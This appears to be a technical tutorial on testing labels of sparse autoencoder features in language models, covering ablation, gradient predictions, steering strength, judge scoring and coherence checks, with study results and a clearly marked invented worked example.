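Testers often ablate the features whose activations have the strongest statistical association with some behavior. Guo and colleagues tested how well the strength of this association predicts the effects of interventions. They used four models with one SAE each, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's main language.

The earlier example about "Turkish" comes from the language task, for which a statistical importance score called FDFI selected 39 features in Gemma 2 9B. Guo and colleagues ablated the features ranked first and 23rd at every token except the first, kept the reconstruction error, and did the same on two other prompts. These are the probabilities of the correct answer:

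| Prompt | No change | Feature ranked first ablated | Feature ranked 23rd ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In Turkey, people commonly speak" | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| "Most people in Lebanon speak" | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| "Italy's most widely spoken language is" | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

On the prompt about Turkey, the ablation that had almost no effect changed the activations four times as much as the other one. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer on all three prompts, so the feature had been lowering it. A label that described the feature as promoting the name of a country's language would have the sign wrong, at least on these prompts. Guo and colleagues chose this example with a rule that required their own method to outperform FDFI, and no other combination of model and task was eligible.

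An association can be perfect on ordinary text and still not predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that two numbers in the activation vector are always equal on ordinary text, and that the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output exactly, but changing only that number leaves the output the same. Ordinary text can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that when an edit moves the activations in a direction along which natural texts don't vary, observations alone can't establish the size or even the sign of the effect.

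Predicting the effect of ablation from averages can also give the wrong sign when a feature's activation and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on one prompt, where each unit of activation lowers the output by 1, and activation 0 on another, where each unit would raise the output by 3. Ablation raises the output by 4 on the first prompt and does nothing on the second, so the average effect is an increase of 2. Multiplying the average activation of 2 by the average sensitivity of +1 instead predicts that ablation will lower the output by 2. In Guo and colleagues' data, this kind of dependence reversed the predicted sign for 4% to 26% of zero ablations, depending on the model.

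They predict effects from the gradient of the output, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. For zero ablation, the predicted effect is

−(sum over tokens of z_j × the output's rate of change along d_j)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. For the 23rd-ranked feature on the prompt about Turkey, the predicted increase in the answer's log-probability was 0.224 standard deviations, and the actual increase was 0.201. Across all single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient had the right sign 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. But Guo and colleagues count the probe as wrong whenever it predicts no change, as it does for features that are inactive on the last token, so its figures aren't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

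Gradients are accurate only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues ablated ten features together on the prompt about Italy, the summed gradients predicted a rise of 0.176, but the output fell by 0.142. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but the tester still has to run the ablation. Gradients also don't show whether a label is right, since a feature can have a large effect on an answer for reasons its label doesn't describe.

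### The same feature in different contexts

An ablation that supports the label on one prompt may have a quite different effect on another. The edit always points along d_j, but later layers combine it with the rest of the text before it reaches the output. To measure how much the effect varies, Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how all the logits changed each time. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

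Hoang and colleagues' simplest measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between the logit changes from each pair of contexts. It is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. If ten contexts split evenly between two opposite directions, it is −1/9. Because a low score has several possible explanations, they use further tests to distinguish them. In all three SAE types, few features had consistent effects along a single direction.

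Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while features associated with operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, had mostly scattered effects.

Removing a feature can have different effects in different prompts even when its label is correct. Suppose the label is "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier". If it is right, removing the feature should lower the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of "dispute" in another. The tester should therefore name the expected word separately for each prompt and check whether its logit falls. If the label is instead something like "promotes Arabic script", removing the feature should have a similar effect in every prompt, and scattered effects would be evidence against the label.

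Hoang and colleagues also tested whether the features for operations affect the model's accuracy. For each task, they selected the features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts, which gave between 4 and 78 features. They ablated each set together, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the result with 20 random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly. The model had answered every prompt correctly before ablation. The table gives its accuracy after ablating the selected features, followed by the average for the random sets:

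| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | 95.7% and 98.3% | 65.1% and 95.7% | 64.3% and 95.8% |
| Finding the word assigned to certain triggers | 76.5% and 93.4% | 18.4% and 93.6% | 19.9% and 94.7% |
| Completing rules about made-up categories | 71.3% and 94.4% | 47.1% and 95.7% | 17.9% and 92.1% |
| Translating a word | 89.9% and 98.7% | 72.9% and 98.2% | 66.0% and 97.5% |

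In all 12 comparisons, removing the selected set left accuracy at least four standard deviations below the average for random sets, so the drop isn't just the effect of removing a few active features. The drop for copying in the ReLU SAE is small, though, at 4.3 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't show what any single feature does. A feature that fires on nearly every prompt for a task might respond to the prompt's format, and removing it could lower accuracy even if it plays no part in copying or translating.

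### When ablation changes nothing

If removing a feature has no effect, the label may be wrong, but the model may also be able to produce the same output another way. Suppose the model writes in Arabic whenever either of two features is above 3, and both have activation 5. Removing either one leaves the other at 5, so the output doesn't change. Removing both stops the Arabic. A tester who removed them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

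SAEs make this more likely because they often split one concept among several features. Part of the concept may also be in the reconstruction error, which the recommended edit deliberately leaves in place. Researchers can ablate related features together and compare the effect with that of ablating control groups of the same size, or switch the feature on in texts where it and its substitutes are inactive. Redundancy may partly explain why switching features on supported more of them than ablation did in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*.

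An ablation can also have no effect because the feature was never active. Bal studied this in an artificial model that had to compress 32 known concepts into eight numbers. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 features each on those eight numbers, a good one that allowed four active features at a time and a deliberately worse one that allowed 13. Bal then paired each concept with the feature whose decoder direction was closest to it, and counted the pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

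| | Good SAE | Worse SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a successful match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched features that never fired on their concept | 2 | 3 |

These five features had cosine similarities of 0.986 or more with their concepts, but ablating them did nothing because they were always at zero. In each case, the model had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single feature for the line, and since its activations can't be negative, the feature fired for one concept and stayed at zero for the other.

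Bal counts the silent feature as a match because the comparison ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, which Bal says is common practice. For one such pair, the signed value is −0.9997, so a tester who kept the sign would see that the feature points away from the concept. The direction still affects the output, since subtracting it from the activations raised the output for the silent concept. Ablation can't reveal this effect because the silent feature has no activation to remove.

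These figures come from a repeat of Bal's original experiment with stricter control over randomness. The abstract still gives the original result for the worse SAE, that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar had no causal effect, but that percentage is 17 of all 22 pairs, and only one of the 17 had passed the bar. On average, 82% of the worse SAE's concepts had a successful match in the repeat, compared with 11% in the original runs. Because the results changed so much between training runs, neither set of figures can be taken as a typical error rate.

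Bal's check of GPT-2 small gives a little evidence that the problem also occurs in language models. Of 83 concepts, seven had a match at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the matched features never fired on its concept. Most labels come from texts where the feature fired, so this problem mainly affects testers who look for features by direction. But all testers should confirm that a feature fires on their test texts before interpreting a null result.

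### When ablation damages something else

A large effect can be just as misleading. Testers often rank features by how much ablating each one worsens the model's predictions, and treat the top features as the most important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in GPT-2, these top features were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close counterpart in an SAE from another training run on the same model and data, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

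The cause is the dominant direction that carries most of the variation in some models' activations. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature that points along it, or with several features whose unwanted parts cancel out. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (60, 0). Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 50, contribute (30, 40) and (30, −40), which add up to (60, 0). If a tester ablates the second feature, (30, 40) remains. The edit halves the dominant part and changes the second coordinate from 0 to 40.

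Most of the damage comes from the part of the feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In the study's experiments on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only this part of each top feature reproduced 88–100% of the harm from removing the whole feature. Keeping the reconstruction error wouldn't have helped, because the edit still subtracts one of two contributions that were supposed to cancel each other.

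Gemma 2 2B and 9B don't have this problem. The dominant direction accounts for less of the variation in these models, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 features, respectively, recurred in other runs. In the affected models, removing the direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back afterward raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A tester using an SAE that someone else trained can instead leave out of the ranking any features that partly align with the direction.

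A feature's label could be accurate or inaccurate whether the feature appears in one run or several. The finding matters for label tests because total damage to predictions is a poor guide to what a feature does. Broken cancellation should harm many predictions, so comparing the effect on the labelled output with the effects on other outputs can often reveal it.

### A swap that works by an unused route

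Even a careful comparison of outputs misses some false positives. In a three-coordinate example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024), the output is the sum of coordinates 2 and 3. Input A is (2, 0, 1) and input B is (0, 0, 0).

A tester swaps A's value along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B. The difference between the two activations has a component along v of length

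(2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0)/√2 = √2

The edit is therefore (1, 1, 0), which raises B's output to 1, the same as A's.

Ablation seems to confirm the result. Removing A's component along v subtracts (1, 1, 0) from (2, 0, 1), which leaves (1, −1, 1). The output is then −1 + 1 = 0, so the model no longer gives its original answer for A. The tester has evidence that v is both sufficient and necessary for the output, although the model never used v to compute it.

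Both interventions work through coordinate 2, which is 0 on both inputs. Swapping the coordinates one at a time reveals the mistake:

| Swapped from A into B | B's new activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Component along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

If v carried the answer in the model's own computation, at least one of its two parts should have an effect by itself, but neither does. Holding coordinate 2 at its natural value of 0 supports the same conclusion. The swap then produces (1, 0, 0) with output 0, and the ablation produces (1, 0, 1) with output 1, so neither intervention changes the output.

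In a language model, nobody knows in advance which parts of a direction later layers ignore. A tester can still compare edited activations with activations from natural text, and look for later neurons or features that become active only after the swap. If holding these at their usual values removes the effect, the swap probably worked through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that trained SAEs generally fail this way, and training gives some protection. In the example, a feature with decoder direction v would write into coordinate 2, which is always 0 on natural inputs, so it would increase the reconstruction error, which training penalizes. But this protection fails if another feature cancels what the first writes into coordinate 2, as happens among features that share a dominant direction.

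## Amplifying a feature and comparing the output with the label

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction while the model generates text, so it works with any prompt. Zero ablation needs texts on which the feature fires, because it can only remove what the feature already contributes. If the label describes the feature's effect on the output, steered text should contain more of the labelled concept than unsteered text. However, a strong enough edit in almost any direction will change the text in some way a reader can describe.

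### The edit and its settings

With d_j for the decoder direction of feature j, steering at strength c replaces the activation vector h with

h' = h + c × d_j / |d_j|

Dividing by the length of d_j makes the length of the edit equal to the size of c. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, holding its activation at a chosen value m. This adds (m − z_j) d_j, so the edit is smaller on tokens where the feature is already active.

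A suitable strength depends on the length of h, which differs greatly between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 10 is therefore 29% of the average length in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model. The length also varies within a text. It averaged only about 840 on the tokens that Qwen generated, so an edit of 1,000 was longer than the average vector it changed.

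Alternatively, the tester can set the strength by its effect. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the edit, p, and with it, q:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the edit shifts them to 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues search for the edit that produces a target divergence, to compare features at equal strength. Otherwise the strongest edits would look the most interpretable, because a model's output is easy to describe when it repeats the same few words after every prompt.

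The sign of c also matters. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so subtracting more than the feature currently contributes creates a state that the feature never produces on natural text. An odd result from such an edit is therefore weaker evidence against a label than an odd result from adding the feature.

The SAE usually determines the layer, but the layer affects how to interpret a null result. Paulo and colleagues found that feature effects were easier to describe in later layers of Gemma 2 9B, probably because these layers are closer to the output.

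The tester also has to choose the tokens at which to amplify the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplify it at every token, including those of the prompt, while Paulo and colleagues start at the prompt's last token. Amplifying it throughout the prompt changes how the model processes the question as well as how it writes the answer. If a steered model answers a cooking question with philosophy, either change could be responsible.

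### Scoring a label against steered text

A judge who knows which concept to expect will tend to find it. Asking "Does this text, which we steered toward gratitude, express gratitude?" encourages the judge to say yes. A better test is to mix the steered text with unsteered text and with text steered by other features at the same strength, without telling the judge which is which.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses an output-based evaluation in which a judge model, GPT-4o mini, receives a label and three sets of text. One set comes from steering the labelled feature and the other two from steering random features. The judge has to pick the set that fits the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

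Each set contains 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, one for each combination of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and four strengths. The strengths are two positive and two negative clamping values that give a divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the judge model with three graduate students on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the model in place of human annotators.

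The negative values make the test noisier because half of each set comes from pushing the feature down, which gives no reason to expect the labelled concept in the output. The random features also make the test easier, as random excerpts do in detection. Comparing the feature with others that have similar labels would show whether the label is precise.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring uses a language model's probabilities instead of its verdict. The scoring model reads a passage, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and computes how probable the label is as the next words. The score is

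average of [ln P(label after steered text) − ln P(label after unsteered text)]

If the label has a probability of 2% after steered text and 0.1% after unsteered text, the difference in log probability is ln 20, or about 3.0. Subtracting the unsteered value corrects for common phrases such as "numbers", which are fairly probable after any passage.

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues drew 40 prompts from texts that activate it and cut each off at the first token on which the feature fires. With ten of the prompts, they found the next tokens whose probability rose most under steering and wrote a label from them. They used the other 30 to score the label. The model wrote at most eight tokens per prompt, so the score reflects immediate effects, not changes in the topic or tone of a longer text.

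At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features of a random SAE, especially at higher strengths. Their labels also scored higher than labels shuffled between features. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had good intervention scores. The feature that promotes words about reputation, for instance, had a detection score of only 0.6.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

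Gur-Arieh and colleagues write labels from a feature's effects in two ways. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, and gives an explainer the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. This doesn't require running the model on any text. The second, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

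They compared these labels with ordinary ones written from activating texts. The table shows how often the judge picked the right set of steered texts. The residual stream is the activation vector that passes from layer to layer, and an MLP is a part of each layer that adds to this vector.

| SAE features | Label from activating texts | VocabProj label | TokenChange label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
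| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. Labels written from effects were clearly better in Gemma's residual stream but had no advantage in GPT-2's. In GPT-2's MLPs, ordinary labels did no better than guessing. Even at the best figure in the table, the judge chose the wrong set for more than four features in ten.

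Labels written from effects are also much worse than ordinary labels at describing what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that fit each label and five unrelated ones. A label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. For Llama's MLP features, 56% of ordinary labels passed, compared with 20% of VocabProj labels and 25% of TokenChange labels. Labels written from both kinds of evidence usually did best. For Gemma features, these labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

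A label can be right about a feature's inputs and wrong about its outputs because the encoder determines when the feature fires, while later layers determine what effect its decoder direction has. One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' features fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" fit both observations. The label "business competition" would describe the feature's inputs well, but it would not predict that the steered text is about battles.

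To see how common such differences are, they read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features, one written from activating texts and one from VocabProj. All the labels had passed the relevant tests. In 41% of the pairs, the two labels were similar. In 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in another 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the one written from activating texts. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against a label that claims only to describe what activates the feature.

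### Choosing features by their output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured which features are suitable for steering. They used the same projection as VocabProj to find the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among those 20. For example, the score is high if the feature fires on "engineer" and its direction also promotes "engineer".

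The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. If a listed token becomes the model's top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

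In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A feature with a low output score may still affect the output through processing in later layers that the list of 20 tokens doesn't capture.

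Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features brought no significant gain. Part of the gain from selecting by output score follows from how the measures are defined, since the output score and the token count depend on the same list of tokens.

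Their results on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, are more independent. There, a judge model rates each text from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. These are the scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
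| SAE steering, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement relative to the first row. Compared with their own repeat of the experiment, however, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The average for selection leaves out every concept whose feature had a low output score, while the figures for the other methods include all concepts. Selection clearly helps by setting aside the features that steer badly, but plain prompting still did about twice as well.

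Good labels are also a poor guide to good steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (October 2025) compared interpretability and steering scores for 90 SAEs on three language models and found a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30. If there are no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

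### One feature at several strengths

Most steering tests use a single strength or a few similar ones, which can hide how the effect changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature with the label "AI self-disclaimer". Its top activating texts typically began with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. They put eight questions to the model, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths:

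| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Subtracting the feature makes disclaimers rarer (left half of the table), which fits the label. Adding it should have kept disclaimers at least as common as before, but it made them much rarer (right half), which contradicts the label. The model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only within one range of strengths.

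The evidence from Qwen is weaker than it looks in the table. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. In the paper's example of the new voice, the model denies being self-reflective but describes itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This answer has the same form as a disclaimer but doesn't contain the stock phrases that the paper's program counts. Some of the apparent switch may therefore be a change of wording, and some a loss of coherence.

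A Gemma feature with a similar label gave much more coherent text. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, the share written mainly as "we" instead of "I" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the variety of words hardly changed. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, since the feature was subtracted, and at least 61% of the answers had both a disclaimer and the new "we". The label leaves out the switch to "we", but the result doesn't show that it is wrong about disclaimers.

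Two other Qwen features responded differently. Amplifying one, whose label was about humans creating art, made philosophical words steadily more common, apart from a small drop at the highest strength. For the other, labelled "metaphysical questions", 88.9% of the outputs at +1000 were loops or jumbled words. Philosophical words almost disappeared because the text had broken down, but a tester could mistake this for a switch.

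Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with the model's philosophical style. A rule they had fixed in advance flagged one possible switch, which they rejected after reading the texts. The rule didn't flag the disclaimer feature. They attribute the lack of further cases to Qwen's text losing variety at the strengths that change its style, and they don't estimate how common switches are. They based their labels on the model's answers to a small set of prompts, so a label based on a large corpus might have covered the second style.

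### Steering three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features, separately and together, with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left answers to practical tasks, such as writing a tomato soup recipe or explaining how to change a tire, intact. Subtracting all three sometimes produced recipes in which codes like "Vc. 100+" replaced quantities or ingredients. They conclude that no single one of these features is necessary for filling a text with sensible content, but the group is.

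The comparison isn't quite fair, because three edits add up. The combined edit had a length of about 955, almost twice that of the single one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore counted outputs with such codes after other edits of similar length:

| Edit | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features, each at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
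| Fifty random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, each at −500 | 0 of 360 |

The three features seem to cause this kind of damage more than other edits. But the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly, and more than 90% of the outputs in the first row had no codes. The program that counts the codes also searches for patterns closely resembling those in the three-feature outputs, so it can easily miss other kinds of damage. The five other sets did worse on a general test for broken text, with 8.3% to 54.2% of outputs failing, compared with 4.2% for the original three.

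The advantage of joint steering only partly held up in other models. In Llama, subtracting three features broke 20.8% of the practical answers, while subtracting one at the same strength broke none. When the single edit was scaled to the same length as the combined one, it broke 12.5% and reduced the variety of words just as much, so the difference in Llama may come mostly from the size of the edit. The damage in Llama appeared both when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the features and when they subtracted them, and the text lost much of its variety. They had predicted that the damage would appear when they added the features and that the text would stay coherent.

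In all three models, however, feature directions did more damage to unrelated tasks than random directions of the same length. In Gemma, adding three features broke 58.3% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions. So a feature that disrupts the text more than a random direction does may only be doing what most features would do. As with ablation, other features at the same strength are a stricter control.

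### Broken text and cue words

Programs that detect broken text can miss most of it. The one that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe as standard flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word six times in a row, or 21 identical characters in a row. It therefore misses text that repeats a whole sentence. When they added the three Qwen features at once, philosophical words appeared in 88.9% of the practical answers. The program flagged nothing, although the variety of words was only 35% of normal.

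One measure of variety in the steered text is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. The texts should be of similar length, since longer texts repeat more words. Another common check is how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. This can favor broken text, because a repeated phrase is easier to predict than a real change of style.

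A judge can also match a label to degenerate text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their evaluation on 800 features with target divergences of 0.5 and 1 and got similar scores, although the texts were more degenerate. In one example, steering a feature for purchasing activities made the model write "purchase" over and over. The judge was instructed to consider the content and not the quality of the writing, so a single repeated word can be enough for a label to pass this test.

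Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got a much cleaner effect in Llama when they amplified a feature with a label about AI capabilities. Words associated with the label, such as "brain" and "intelligence", appeared in 50% to 80% of answers to the three practical tasks, compared with none without steering. The answers had slightly more varied wording than usual, and 83.3% were intact. Random disruption is unlikely to produce that result, although word counts still don't measure how well the answers express the concept.

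Some features promote only a particular word or the words that usually follow it. Arad and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that fires on "primary". Steering it at high strength made the model continue "She saw a" with "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who had labelled the feature "primary education" might take this output as support for the label. Steering a feature for "contact" produced "lenses". Steering these features seems to put the model in the state it would be in after reading the word, so it predicts what usually comes next.

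Another of their features promotes "hair". At a moderate strength, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a high strength it wrote only "hair". Even the sensible sentence doesn't show whether the feature represents the concept or only promotes the word. To find out, the tester can remove the cue word and its relatives from the steered texts before the judge reads them. A feature for gratitude should still produce sentences like "I couldn't have managed without you". If nothing recognizable remains, "promotes the word 'thank'" is the better description. The same check would apply to supposed reasoning features that make a model write "wait".

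### Weighing success against coherence

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring an intervention's success together with the loss of coherence it causes. It found that interventions based on interpretability methods often damaged coherence and did worse than prompting. Later work also measures both quantities but combines them in different ways.

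Arad and colleagues choose the strength that gives the highest ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Text that repeats one word, such as "hair hair hair", can have both high success and low perplexity, so they also discard strengths at which more than three of the listed tokens appear per continuation.

AxBench handles the problem differently, by taking the harmonic mean of its ratings, so one low rating pulls down the whole score. A text rated 2 for the concept, 0 for fluency and 2 for following the instruction has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. This works only if the fluency rating reflects the failure, so it is still useful to measure repetition as well.

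A single score also depends on how the tester chose the strength. If someone tries 14 strengths and reports the best, some of the success will be luck. For AxBench, Arad and colleagues used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and five others to measure the result. A tester can do the same, and can also report success and coherence at every strength for the labelled feature and its controls. If the concept becomes more common only at strengths where the text also breaks down, the test hasn't shown that the label describes the feature's effect.

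## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or reject the label

A feature may fire on most of the texts its label describes, also fire on one kind of similar text that the label excludes, and have no visible effect when a tester amplifies it. Results like these more often show which part of a label is wrong than that the whole label is true or false. The tester can then revise that part and test the new label.

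### From a pattern of results to a verdict

| Result | Verdict | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on most matching texts and few near misses, and changes the output as predicted | Keep the label for both inputs and outputs | Whether matched control features do as well |
| Misses many matching texts but rarely fires on others | Narrow the label to the cases that activate the feature | Whether another feature fires on the missing cases |
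| Fires on one consistent kind of near miss | Broaden the label, or name what both kinds of text share | Whether a cue explains both |
| Fires on two unrelated kinds of text | Split the label into two parts | Whether each part passes its own test |
| Fires as predicted, but changing it has no effect | Keep the label as a claim about inputs only | Whether the feature was active, and whether related features compensate |
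| Fires as predicted, but changes something else in the output | Write separate labels for inputs and outputs | Whether control features have the same effect |
| Fires with no clear pattern, but has a consistent effect | Label only the effect | Whether the effect recurs on new prompts |
| Makes errors of both kinds with no pattern, or does no better than with a shuffled label | Reject the label and leave the feature without one | Whether the test texts were valid |
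| Neither passes nor fails clearly | Leave the label undecided | Whether more texts would settle it |

A label with low sensitivity should usually be narrowed, but if another feature has absorbed some of the matching cases, the accurate label is the broad one with an exception for those cases. If a feature misses most matching texts but fires on a consistent group of other texts, the label probably describes the wrong property. The tester should then write a new label based on the texts that activate the feature.

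An accurate label can still be of little use. If tests narrow "fraud" to "credit card fraud", the new label may be accurate, but the feature can't help someone who wants to monitor a model for fraud in general.

### One invented feature from start to finish

The feature, texts and numbers in this example are all invented. Feature 5170 has the label "weather", which the tester takes to mean any statement about the weather, past, present or future. The feature counts as active on a text if its highest activation there exceeds 1. To pass, it must fire on at least 80% of matching texts and at most 10% of near misses, with 95% confidence in each case. The tester runs 25 texts of each of eight kinds:

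| Kind of text (invented data) | Label predicts firing | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Yes | 24 of 25 |
| Current weather | Yes | 3 of 25 |
| Past weather | Yes | 1 of 25 |
| Seasonal averages | Yes | 2 of 25 |
| Pollen and air-quality forecasts | No | 22 of 25 |
| Forecasts of elections or prices | No | 1 of 25 |
| Travel plans for the next day | No | 0 of 25 |
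| Advertisements for raincoats | No | 0 of 25 |

The label fails both requirements, since the feature fires on only 30 of 100 matching texts and on 23 of 100 near misses. But nearly all the errors fit a pattern in which the feature responds to forecasts rather than to weather in general, and fires on pollen forecasts almost as often as on weather forecasts. The tester therefore changes the label to "forecasts of weather, pollen or air quality". The new label is narrower because it excludes other texts about weather, and broader because it includes pollen and air quality.

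Forecasts often contain the word "tomorrow", so the tester uses 20 sets of four sentences to check whether the feature is responding to that word. The average activation is 7.1 for forecasts with the word, such as "Rain will reach the coast tomorrow", and 6.6 for forecasts without it. For other sentences, such as "The train will reach the coast tomorrow", it is 0.5 with the word and 0.2 without it. On average, being a forecast raises a sentence's activation by 6.5 and containing the word raises it by 0.4, so the word explains very little of the activation.

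The tester then tries the revised label on new texts. The feature fires on 91 of 100 matching texts and 3 of 100 near misses, which include reports of yesterday's pollen count. In a random sample of 100 firings from a corpus, 90 are on forecasts that fit the label.

The tester had also predicted that the feature helps the model write weather words. Ablating it in 60 new forecasts, all of which activate it, lowers the logit of the next weather word by 0.02 on average. Ablating any one of 20 matched control features lowers it by 0.00 to 0.05. Ablating the feature together with its three closest neighbors makes no clear difference either. When the tester amplifies the feature, 2% of continuations contain a forecast, compared with 1% to 3% for the controls. The tester therefore leaves any claim about outputs out of the final label.

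| Test record | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Feature | Model M, layer 12, SAE version 2, feature 5170 |
| Original label | "Weather" |
| Final label | "Fires on forecasts of weather, pollen or air quality, rarely on reports of current or past conditions; no effect on outputs found" |
| Rule for firing | Highest activation in the text above 1, chosen on 50 separate texts |
| Pass marks | At least 80% of matching texts, at most 10% of near misses, 95% confidence |
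| Texts | English, 15 to 30 words, written by model A; a person who hadn't seen the activations checked them; prompts and texts in the attached file |
| Revisions | One, after 200 texts, none of which the final test reused |
| Final firing test | 91 of 100 matching texts; 3 of 100 near misses; 90 of 100 random firings fit the label |
| Minimal edits | 20 sets; forecast adds 6.5, "tomorrow" adds 0.4 |
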